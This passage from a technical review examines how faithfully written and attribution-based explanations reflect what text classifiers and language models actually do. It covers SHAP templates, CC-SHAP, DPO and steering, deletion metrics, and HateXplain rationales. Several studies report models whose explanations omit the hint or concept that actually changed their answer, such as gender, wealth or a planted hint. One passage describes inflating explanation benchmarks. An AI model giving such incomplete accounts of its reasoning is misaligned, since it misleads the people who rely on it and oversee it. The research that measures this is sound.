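A template removes the writer's discretion because a program fills in a fixed sentence, such as "The word 'immigrants' raised the hate score by 0.41, more than any other word." The program takes the sign, rank and value directly from the attribution scores, so the sentence is as faithful as the score it reports.

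The designer still has to choose the wording, because a template can print an exact Shapley value and still give the reader a false idea of the classifier. For example, "'Martians' raised the score by 0.25" sounds like the effect of that word alone, but 0.15 of it is half of the effect that the word shares with "pests".

Templates are also unpopular. Across all the kinds of explanation that Feustel and colleagues tested, laypeople rated the usefulness of the template answers at 2.49 out of 5 and the GPT answers at 3.94. The templates were sometimes stiff and technical, so better writing might close some of the gap. A designer could ask a language model to smooth out the sentences, but that gives the model another chance to change the content. In the same study, the designers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier for users and explained this in the prompt, but GPT sometimes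 still treated blue bars as negative, which is the usual convention.

A study by He and Martens tested whether rewriting could correct errors instead of adding them. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe the four most important features in each of 100 cases from five datasets. They did this four times and kept the worst set, in which 31 narratives had at least one error. A checker model then compared each narrative with the SHAP table and told a writer model which features had the wrong sign, rank or value. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the checker found 30 flawed narratives at first, 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The initial count varied slightly with the checker model.

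The revisions started from the worst set, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the same checker both guided them and counted the remaining errors. Even so, the loop is an inexpensive safeguard against mismatches that readers might not notice, because software looks for them before anyone reads the text.

The gains nearly disappeared when He and Martens added a model that suggested edits for coherence. The number of flawed narratives, which had fallen from 30 to 20, rose to 28, and rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860. The editor grouped similar features to make the text flow, which disturbed their order of importance, and some of its suggested edits reversed an effect to fit common sense. A designer who wants text that is both readable and accurate should therefore run the check after the last edit.

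### How far a model's scores and its explanation diverge

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, the measure mentioned earlier that compares the SHAP scores behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation. It divides each word's SHAP score by the total size of all the scores, averages these shares over the tokens of the output, and compares the two sets of shares by their cosine similarity:

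$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

Here $a_j$ is word $j$'s share for the answer and $e_j$ its share for the explanation. Suppose a language model labels the sentence "Martians are pests", and the three words have SHAP scores of 0.25, 0 and 0.55, which become shares of 0.31, 0 and 0.69. If the shares for its explanation are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, CC-SHAP is 0.77. If the explanation instead depended mostly on "are", with shares of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, CC-SHAP is 0.16.

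Parcalabescu and Frank tested eleven open models, from GPT-2 to the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. For explanations written after the answer, average scores on three of their tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical shares. Chat-tuned models usually scored higher than their base versions. All of these models are now obsolete, so the result matters mostly as the start of this line of research.

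CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example, which made large studies impractical. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) replaced SHAP with two faster methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. Layer Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from blank to complete. The resulting Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations of them, from Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

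Admoni and colleagues ranked the input words by their attribution scores for the answer and for the explanation, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, depending on the model and the dataset, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with Integrated Gradients. The measured agreement therefore depends heavily on the attribution method. Agreement also varied a lot among explanations of the same answer. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's worst explanation out of five averaged 0.05 and its best 0.32. Scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so a consistent explanation doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

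AlMarri and colleagues asked language models whether each feature in their financial data would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the answers with SHAP values. They determined the actual direction of impact from the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values. The models' answers matched this direction for 25% of features with Qwen 2.5 7B and 50% with Gemma 2 9B, where guessing would give 33%. Also asking for a short rationale raised the range to 29–57%.

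The wording of the question weakens this result. AlMarri and colleagues asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", without specifying a company or borrower. A model could give a sensible answer about finance and still be marked wrong because its own predictions behaved differently. The study shows that these small models' general statements are a poor guide to their behaviour, which is a reason for caution, but it doesn't test explanations of single decisions.

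### Whether agreement with scores is faithfulness

CC-SHAP and the Self-Consistency Bank compare the scores for an answer with the scores for its explanation, without using the explanation's meaning. Suppose a language model flags the moderator's post because of "immigrants" and then writes, "The word 'immigrants' played no part in my decision." Both the answer and the explanation depend heavily on "immigrants" being in the post, so their scores could agree closely even though the explanation is false.

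Parcalabescu and Frank call their measure self-consistency and argue that it is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might answer and explain through different internal processes that happen to use the same words. It may not even be necessary. A truthful explanation that one word decided the answer may have to draw on the rest of the sentence to describe that word's role, which would lower the measured agreement.

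The scores can also be wrong. The SHAP scores that Xie and Al-Moubayed computed missed the direction of the effects in GPT-2, even though the plain weights of the same linear classifier tracked it with a correlation of 0.41. An explanation that agreed perfectly with those scores would have contained the same errors.

Attribution methods don't agree on which explanations are good. In the Self-Consistency Bank, LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures on average, though Admoni and colleagues describe them as moderate agreement.

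LIME and SHAP are valuable to the extent that they predict how the original model behaves on nearby inputs, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* judges written explanations by the same test. If a written explanation agrees with attribution scores, that is at best a clue that it might pass this test.

### Training the writer on scores

Admoni and colleagues also tried to close the gap. For each question they took the explanation whose scores best matched those of the answer and the one that matched worst. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred texts without showing it the rejected ones. These are the results for the larger Llama model on ECQA, measured with LIME:

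| Model that writes the explanation | Whose answer it explains | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Its own | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The untrained model's | 0.114 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its own | 0.107 |
| DPO | The untrained model's | 0.202 |
| DPO | Its own | 0.206 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the correlation by 37 to 41%, though the paper's abstract reports only that it failed to match DPO's gains. DPO's gain was modest. The untrained model reached a correlation of 0.313 when the researchers counted only the best of five explanations, so generating several explanations and keeping the best match would raise the correlation more than DPO did. But this would require computing scores for every candidate each time a user wanted an explanation.

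DPO only slightly reduced accuracy and plausibility. Accuracy on ECQA fell from 70.3% to 69.7%, and three annotators' plausibility rating of the models' explanations fell from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3.

The improvement mostly didn't carry over to attribution methods other than the one that supplied the training data. When Admoni and colleagues trained the larger model on ECQA with Integrated Gradients and tested it with LIME, the correlation was 0.177 both before and after training. They argue that DPO didn't merely exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved, although they hadn't trained for it. But they computed cosine similarity from the same method's scores, so a quirk of LIME could raise both measures. Qwen 2.5 7B also showed almost no gain, and its median correlation fell from 0.242 to 0.232. DPO made the Llama explanations agree somewhat better with a chosen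 attribution method, but nobody has yet shown that this made them more faithful.

### Steering the writer with scores

In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) judge written explanations with a test that doesn't involve attribution scores. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. A second language model judges whether the explanation mentions the hint, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges about 93% of the time.

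The method uses attribution scores, though not SHAP values. It relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network and divides the credit among the input words at each layer. This gives each word of the question a relevance $R_i$ between 0 and 1. While the model writes its explanation, the software increases the attention that three middle layers pay to each of those words:

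$$A'_i = A_i + \alpha R_i$$

$A_i$ is the model's normal attention to word $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the hint drove the answer, its words should have high relevance, and the extra attention pulls the explanation back towards them. The method needs no training, and Alon and colleagues set $\alpha$ as high as they could without making the text repetitive.

They tested it on 1,000 switched answers for each of four kinds of hint. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's explanations credited the hint, without and with steering. The general prompt asked for the reasons behind the choice, while the pointed prompt asked the model to list any outside hint separately.

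| Hint | General prompt | Pointed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6% → 15.9% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
| Answer hidden in markup | 3.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 13.4% |
| Someone's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 59.4% → 65.6% |
| Answer hidden in grading code | 2.8% → 10.7% | 24.5% → 25.8% |

Steering helped in every row, and Qwen 2.5 7B also improved with all four hints. Adjusting the steering strength separately for each explanation raised Llama's four results with the general prompt to 32.0%, 15.2%, 62.3% and 34.0%. The gains were smaller when Alon and colleagues replaced relevance propagation with a simpler summary of the model's attention, so the quality of the scores seems to matter too. The steering results are better evidence than the DPO result that attribution scores can make written explanations more faithful.

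For three of the four hints, the pointed prompt without steering beat the general prompt with steering. That advantage is partly artificial, since a designer usually won't know there is a hint to ask about. Steering doesn't require that knowledge, but it needs access to the model's internals, so designers can't use it if they only have access to a model through a company's interface.

The test also uses only examples in which the hint changed the answer, so it catches explanations that leave out a real cause but not explanations that credit a hint that made no difference. More attention to certain words could plausibly increase mentions of hints whether or not they affected the answer. With the general prompt and a fixed strength, most of Llama's explanations still left out the hint that had changed its answer.

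## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

The hint test works because the researchers add the cause to the input themselves. With a real post, nobody knows in advance what caused the output, so researchers usually start from the explanation and change the parts of the input that it cites or leaves out.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for explanations of text models, proposed two measures that many later studies use. Let $s$ be the model's probability for the label it predicted, $x$ the full text and $R$ the words that the explanation cites:

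$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after deleting the cited words. Higher is better, because a large fall means the output depended on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the cited words remain. Lower is better here, although the name suggests the opposite.

The classifier gives "Martians are pests" a score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.20 when "pests" is removed and to 0.50 when only "pests" is kept. An explanation that cites only "pests" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. An explanation that cites only "Martians" does worse on both measures because its comprehensiveness is lower (0.40) and its sufficiency is higher (0.70).

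Citing both words does better still, with scores of 0.80 and 0, and citing the whole post always gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are only fair between explanations of the same length. To turn a list of scores into a set of cited words, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring words, using the average number that human annotators marked in that dataset. They also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

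Infidelity tests the scores themselves instead of a selection of words. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, defined it as

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For text, $I$ can have a 1 for each word the test hides and a 0 for each visible word. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ is then the sum of the hidden words' scores, which is the predicted fall in the model's output. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

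The choice of which words to hide, and how often, can determine which method does best on the test. In the Martians post, the SHAP scores are 0.25, 0 and 0.55, while the leave-one-out scores are 0.40, 0 and 0.70.

| Words the test hides | Infidelity of SHAP scores | Infidelity of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0.015 | 0 |
| Every combination, equally often | 0.013 | 0.026 |

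Leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of removing a single word because the software computes them by removing one word at a time. But they overestimate the effect of hiding "Martians" and "pests" together. Yeh and colleagues show that many attribution methods achieve the best possible score on the infidelity measure for some choice of input changes, so a favourable result may only mean that the test resembled the method.

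All three measures suit an attribution display better than a written explanation, which may contain no scores and cite no particular words.

### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, which could be words A, B, C and D. The model gives the full text a score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's top two words, and infidelity is measured by hiding one word at a time.

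| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure. Removing A lowers the model's score more than removing any other single word, and the explanation that gives A a 12 exactly predicts the effect of each single removal. But A and B alone get a score of only 1, so they are a poor basis for the output. Deleting C and D leaves only A and B, so the score drops sharply, and the explanation that cites C and D has the best comprehensiveness. The numbers are contrived, but the model isn't strange, since adding a word never lowers its score.

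Similar disagreements occur with real models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces an attribution method that came second on Llama and third on Mistral when the test deleted words in order of importance. It did slightly worse when the test restored words in that order, but better on measures that use the whole distribution of scores. The paper's explanation is that the method spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can change their order.

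Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures assess different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. The general definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of words leaves unclear what is being claimed. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the output depended on those words, and sufficiency tests the claim that they were enough to produce it. Infidelity tests the scores as predictions of how much the output will change. An evaluator also has to choose which altered texts to compare with the original and how to combine the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

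On this view, the purpose of the explanation should settle the choice. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 to each of the paired factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

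Testing one factor at a time doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, an applicant with both problems gains nothing by fixing one, so the test attributes the penalty to neither factor.

A user who asks the moderator which words to remove from a post needs an explanation with high comprehensiveness. A moderator who suspects that the word "immigrants" is enough to get any post flagged is asking about sufficiency. Computing the right measure reliably is a further problem.

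### Deleted words and random words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency share SHAP's problem with unfamiliar input. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the removal method matters. They kept the 20% of words that an attribution method scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the model's original output than the attribution method's selection did, so chance would produce 50%.

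The study used attention and gradients as attribution methods, not SHAP, and covered seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. In Qwen 2.5, its win rate on the same task was about 77% with both. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement gave higher ones on long film reviews for most models.

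In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, the win rate under deletion was below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. But 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were about as good as randomly chosen words.

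Comprehensiveness scores are easy to misread without a random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues reported one for film reviews, where words chosen by LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Basu and Chakraborty also tested steps of written reasoning instead of words. In one case, the chosen steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of random selections, because removing almost any part of that reasoning would have changed the answer.

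A developer can also inflate these measures deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects altered inputs and handles them differently from normal ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of *random* word scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the developer trained the system with the test in mind.

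### SHAP and language models' rankings of classroom sentences

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used deletion to compare SHAP with sentences chosen by language models. They used 6,005 transcript segments, each covering 15 minutes of an elementary mathematics lesson. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight BERT-type models on 4,775 segments and ran the deletion tests on the other 1,230.

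For the trained models, SHAP scored each sentence's contribution to the predicted rating. The researchers prompted nine open language models, without training them, to rate each segment and then rank the ten most influential sentences. They deleted up to ten sentences, one at a time, and had the same model rate the rest. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The figures below for random deletion are the reported averages per sentence, multiplied by ten.

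| Model | Source of the ranking | Fall in rating after ten ranked sentences | Fall after ten random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |

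Both kinds of ranking beat random deletion, but the shifts are small for a scale of 1 to 7. Across models, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.33 for SHAP and from 0.03 to 0.39 for the language models' lists, with averages of 0.18 and 0.17. These overall figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that SHAP typically produced larger shifts.

SHAP looks better in the details. The trained models' ratings varied much less from segment to segment, so a given shift means more for them. Relative to the standard deviation of each model's ratings, the shifts ranged from about 0.2 to 1.1 for SHAP and from 0.04 to 0.3 for the lists. SHAP's order was also more sensible, because its early deletions had the largest effects, while the largest shift for Qwen3 235B came from the tenth sentence, which its list ranked least important.

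These figures average rises and falls, which can cancel out. If deleting a sentence raises one segment's rating by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5, the average is zero even though both deletions changed a rating. The sentences may therefore have more influence than the table shows.

The bigger problem is that SHAP explained one group of models and the lists came from another, so a difference between the groups could reflect the explanations or the models. The trained models had learned very little. Their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from predicting the median rating every time. The prompted models' errors ranged from 1.02 to 1.98.

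The ranking prompt also asked which sentences had influenced an expert's rating, although the rating supplied was a model's prediction. The language models were therefore explaining a rating described as human, so their lists are poor evidence of how well they can explain their own judgements.

Bueno and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model by swapping explanations among three trained models and three prompted language models. Deleting the sentences the language models chose changed the trained models' ratings much less than deleting the sentences SHAP chose. This comparison uses the same trained model for both sets of deletions, but it favours SHAP because SHAP had access to that model's outputs and the language models did not.

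The researchers also tried the reverse swap, deleting sentences that SHAP had chosen for a trained model and measuring the change in a prompted model's rating. The first deletion often caused a large jump, and later ones added little, so some sentences apparently mattered to both kinds of model. But the researchers never ran SHAP on the prompted models, so the study doesn't show whether SHAP would explain a language model more faithfully than the model's own list does. It does show that SHAP found sentences that mattered to the models it was explaining.

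### Predicting the model's next answer

Deletion tests don't measure what someone could learn from an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested simulatability, with a language model in place of a human observer. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including questions the passages don't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage.

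A small open model answered both questions. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's second answer from the two questions and the first answer, initially without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The gain is the rise in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's second answer.

For the attribution-based explanations, Hong and Roth used a version of SHAP adapted to models that generate text. They used a template to state that the model had mainly relied on a particular sentence or word. In the rewritten version, GPT-4o mini turned the same evidence into one fluent sentence. For the other explanations, each model either justified its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step before answering.

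| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

If this pattern carries over to moderation, the red word on the moderator's screen may be of little help. Naming the top word didn't help GPT-5-mini at all, presumably because a word like "Arthur" reveals little about how a model will answer a different question. But Hong and Roth didn't test classifiers, and "immigrants" might be more informative about a classifier that reacts to the same word in every post.

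The result for quoted sentences looks encouraging, and some of it comes from the attribution scores. With Llama, quoting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage, so choosing the sentence with SHAP added about 12 points.

Some of those 12 points may not reflect knowledge of the model. The prompts for GPT-5-mini contained no passage, so a quoted sentence also supplied facts about the topic. The sentence that best answers one question about a passage is more likely than a random one to help answer another, especially since SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones. GPT-5-mini could have improved by reading the sentence and answering the second question itself. Giving it the passage from the start would remove this advantage.

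The gain also depended on the predictor. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's quoted sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9. In another test, they trained a small model to imitate the larger models' answers, with or without their explanations. Adding attributed sentences changed how well the small model imitated them by between −1.0 and 0.2 points.

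Step-by-step reasoning did best with both predictors, but most of its gain wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answer:

| Model whose answer GPT-5-mini predicts | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
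| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

A model's own reasoning was always the most helpful, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points, or about 2 on average. Most of the gain came from information about the task, such as whether the passage contained an answer, so a gain of 24 points overstates how much the reasoning reveals about Llama specifically. The reasoning could still be faithful, because three models may well answer a question in the same way for the same reason.

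The rewriter's fluent sentences gained only about 2 points, compared with 10 to 17 for the template, although both received the same top-ranked evidence. In one example, the template quoted a full sentence about a method invented in 1804 and patented by the engineer Arthur Woolf. The rewrite kept only the patent, which the first question had asked about, and dropped anything that might have helped with a different question. A designer who uses a language model to turn attribution scores into prose could lose information in the same way, even if every statement in the prose is correct.

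### What generated explanations leave out

Written explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's experience, rather than particular words, so Matton tests them by changing concepts in the input. The language model GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions that each change or remove one concept. Because the new versions are ordinary sentences, the test avoids the damaged text that makes deletion results hard to interpret.

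The causal effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of the model's answers when the concept changes from its original value $c$ to another value $c'$:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of alternative values, $Y$ is the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The implied effect of a concept is the share of the model's explanations that present it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. If a model is faithful, its explanations often mention the concepts that changed its answers and rarely mention the others.

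Matton's opening example is a choice between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With only the applicants' genders swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

The main experiments used 30 questions from each of two datasets, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind current ones. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30, in the same order. The uncertainty intervals overlap a lot, so these results don't establish that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful.

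The individual omissions are more informative than the averages. One question described a rich man who was checking an oven and a low-income man who was asking for help with measurements, then asked which of them was generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations |
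|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered that the question could not be determined, and attributed this to the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton suggests that safety training had taught the models to avoid judgements about social groups, and that their explanations concealed this. Avoiding such judgements may be desirable, but the reason the models gave was incomplete at best.

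GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness on this question even though it almost never mentioned one of the two concepts that mattered. With only three concepts, one correct mention can outweigh a serious omission, so a designer who uses this test should check each concept as well as the overall score.

Claude's explanations had a similar omission on a medical question that didn't involve a social group. The question was about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

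GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites questions for this test, and the test can miss the influence of closely related concepts. For example, if a question gives both a job title and a salary, removing one may barely change the model's answer because the model can infer it from the other.

A designer could adapt this test to check whether attribution scores make the moderator's written explanations more faithful. Software would replace "immigrants" with "tourists" in many posts and record how much the classifier's output changed. A language model would explain each original decision twice, once with the SHAP scores in its prompt and once without. If the scores help, the explanations written with them should mention the group more often than those written without them where the swap changed the output, and no more often where it didn't.

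## Comparing explanations with the words people marked

Deletion tests and concept swaps require running the model again on altered text. Rationale alignment is easier to measure, because software only has to compare the words an explanation cites with the words people marked. For hate speech, these marks usually come from the *HateXplain* dataset (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020).

### How HateXplain collected its marks

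Mathew and colleagues gathered 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept 253 of the 621 who took part in a pilot. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. The researchers excluded from their analysis 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

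When the majority labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. They weren't always the people who had labelled the post, so some may have been justifying someone else's decision. The average post has 23 tokens, and workers highlighted between five and six of them. Posts labelled normal have no highlights.

Suppose three workers read "Martians are pests". All three mark "pests", and one also marks "Martians". Averaging their marks gives 0.33 for "Martians", 0 for "are" and 1 for "pests". A function called softmax then turns the averages into weights that add up to 1, here 0.27, 0.20 and 0.53. "Are" gets nearly as much weight as "Martians", although nobody marked it, so Mathew and colleagues use a setting called the temperature to shift weight towards the words marked most often. At a temperature of 0.2, the weights would be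 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96.

The weights are a target for training models. Measuring overlap usually requires a yes-or-no label for each word, and a majority vote on this post would keep only "pests".

### Token F1, intersection over union and AUPRC

Let $E$ be the words an explanation cites and $R$ the words people marked. Precision $P$ is the share of cited words that people marked, and recall $Q$ is the share of marked words that the explanation cites. Two common measures of overlap are

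$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E \cup R|}$$

SHAP's top two words for the Martians post are "pests" and "Martians", but "pests" is the only word a majority of annotators marked. Precision is therefore 0.5 and recall is 1, which gives a token F1 of 0.67 and an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5.

For a single post, either measure can be calculated from the other, since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). They can differ over a whole dataset because the "IOU F1" used by DeYoung and colleagues counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5. SHAP's two words would fall just short of that threshold.

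AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses the whole ranking of words instead of a fixed selection. Software lowers a cut-off through the scores, calculates precision and recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. SHAP ranks "pests" first, so its AUPRC is a perfect 1. It would fall to 0.5 if "Martians" came first. A random ranking scores well above zero, averaging about 0.31 in a post of 23 tokens with five marked.

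### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

A written explanation that cites only "pests" scores a perfect 1 on both token F1 and IoU. SHAP scores 0.67 and 0.5 because it also highlights the group's name, "Martians", even though hiding that word lowers the classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.50.

None of these measures uses the classifier. If the platform replaced the classifier with a different one and kept the explanation, the scores would stay the same. Rationale alignment therefore measures plausibility, and it matches faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the same words that people do.

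Mathew and colleagues themselves use token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC to measure plausibility, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues make the same division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical classification of attribution methods, also separates alignment with annotations from faithfulness. It points out that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against, which is a problem for Aziz's use of HateXplain marks as ground truth.

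The comparison is also difficult when the model's prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, but the words people marked only justify the label they chose. BERT labeled one antisemitic post offensive, while annotators had labeled it hateful. BERT relied on several of the words they had marked, so the overlap doesn't explain why it chose a different label.

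A classifier can also score well on alignment while relying on a bad shortcut. The three most common content words in HateXplain's hate speech rationales all refer to ethnic or religious groups. A classifier that flags any post containing "immigrants" could therefore agree well with annotators on hateful posts, because they often mark the group's name too. It would also wrongly flag normal posts containing the word, such as the one about the bakery, but alignment can't reveal those errors because HateXplain has no marks for normal posts.

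### When human marks can stand in for faithfulness

The comparison works best when researchers know which words the model uses. They could plant a made-up word in every hateful training post and nowhere else. The model might not learn to use that word, so they would also need to check that adding or removing it changes the trained model's output. If it does, an explanation's overlap with the planted word would be a reasonable measure of faithfulness.

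Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested attribution methods on planted decision rules. The models return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. These probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, which can hide the effect of a word. If either of two cues is enough for a decision, removing one might reduce the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. SHAP scores calculated from log-odds identified these either-or rules more reliably than scores calculated from probabilities, but did worse on rules that required both cues and had no consistent advantage on natural text. Researchers can attribute such errors to the scoring method when they have planted the rule, whereas low agreement with words people marked could mean either that the method was wrong or that the model used different words.

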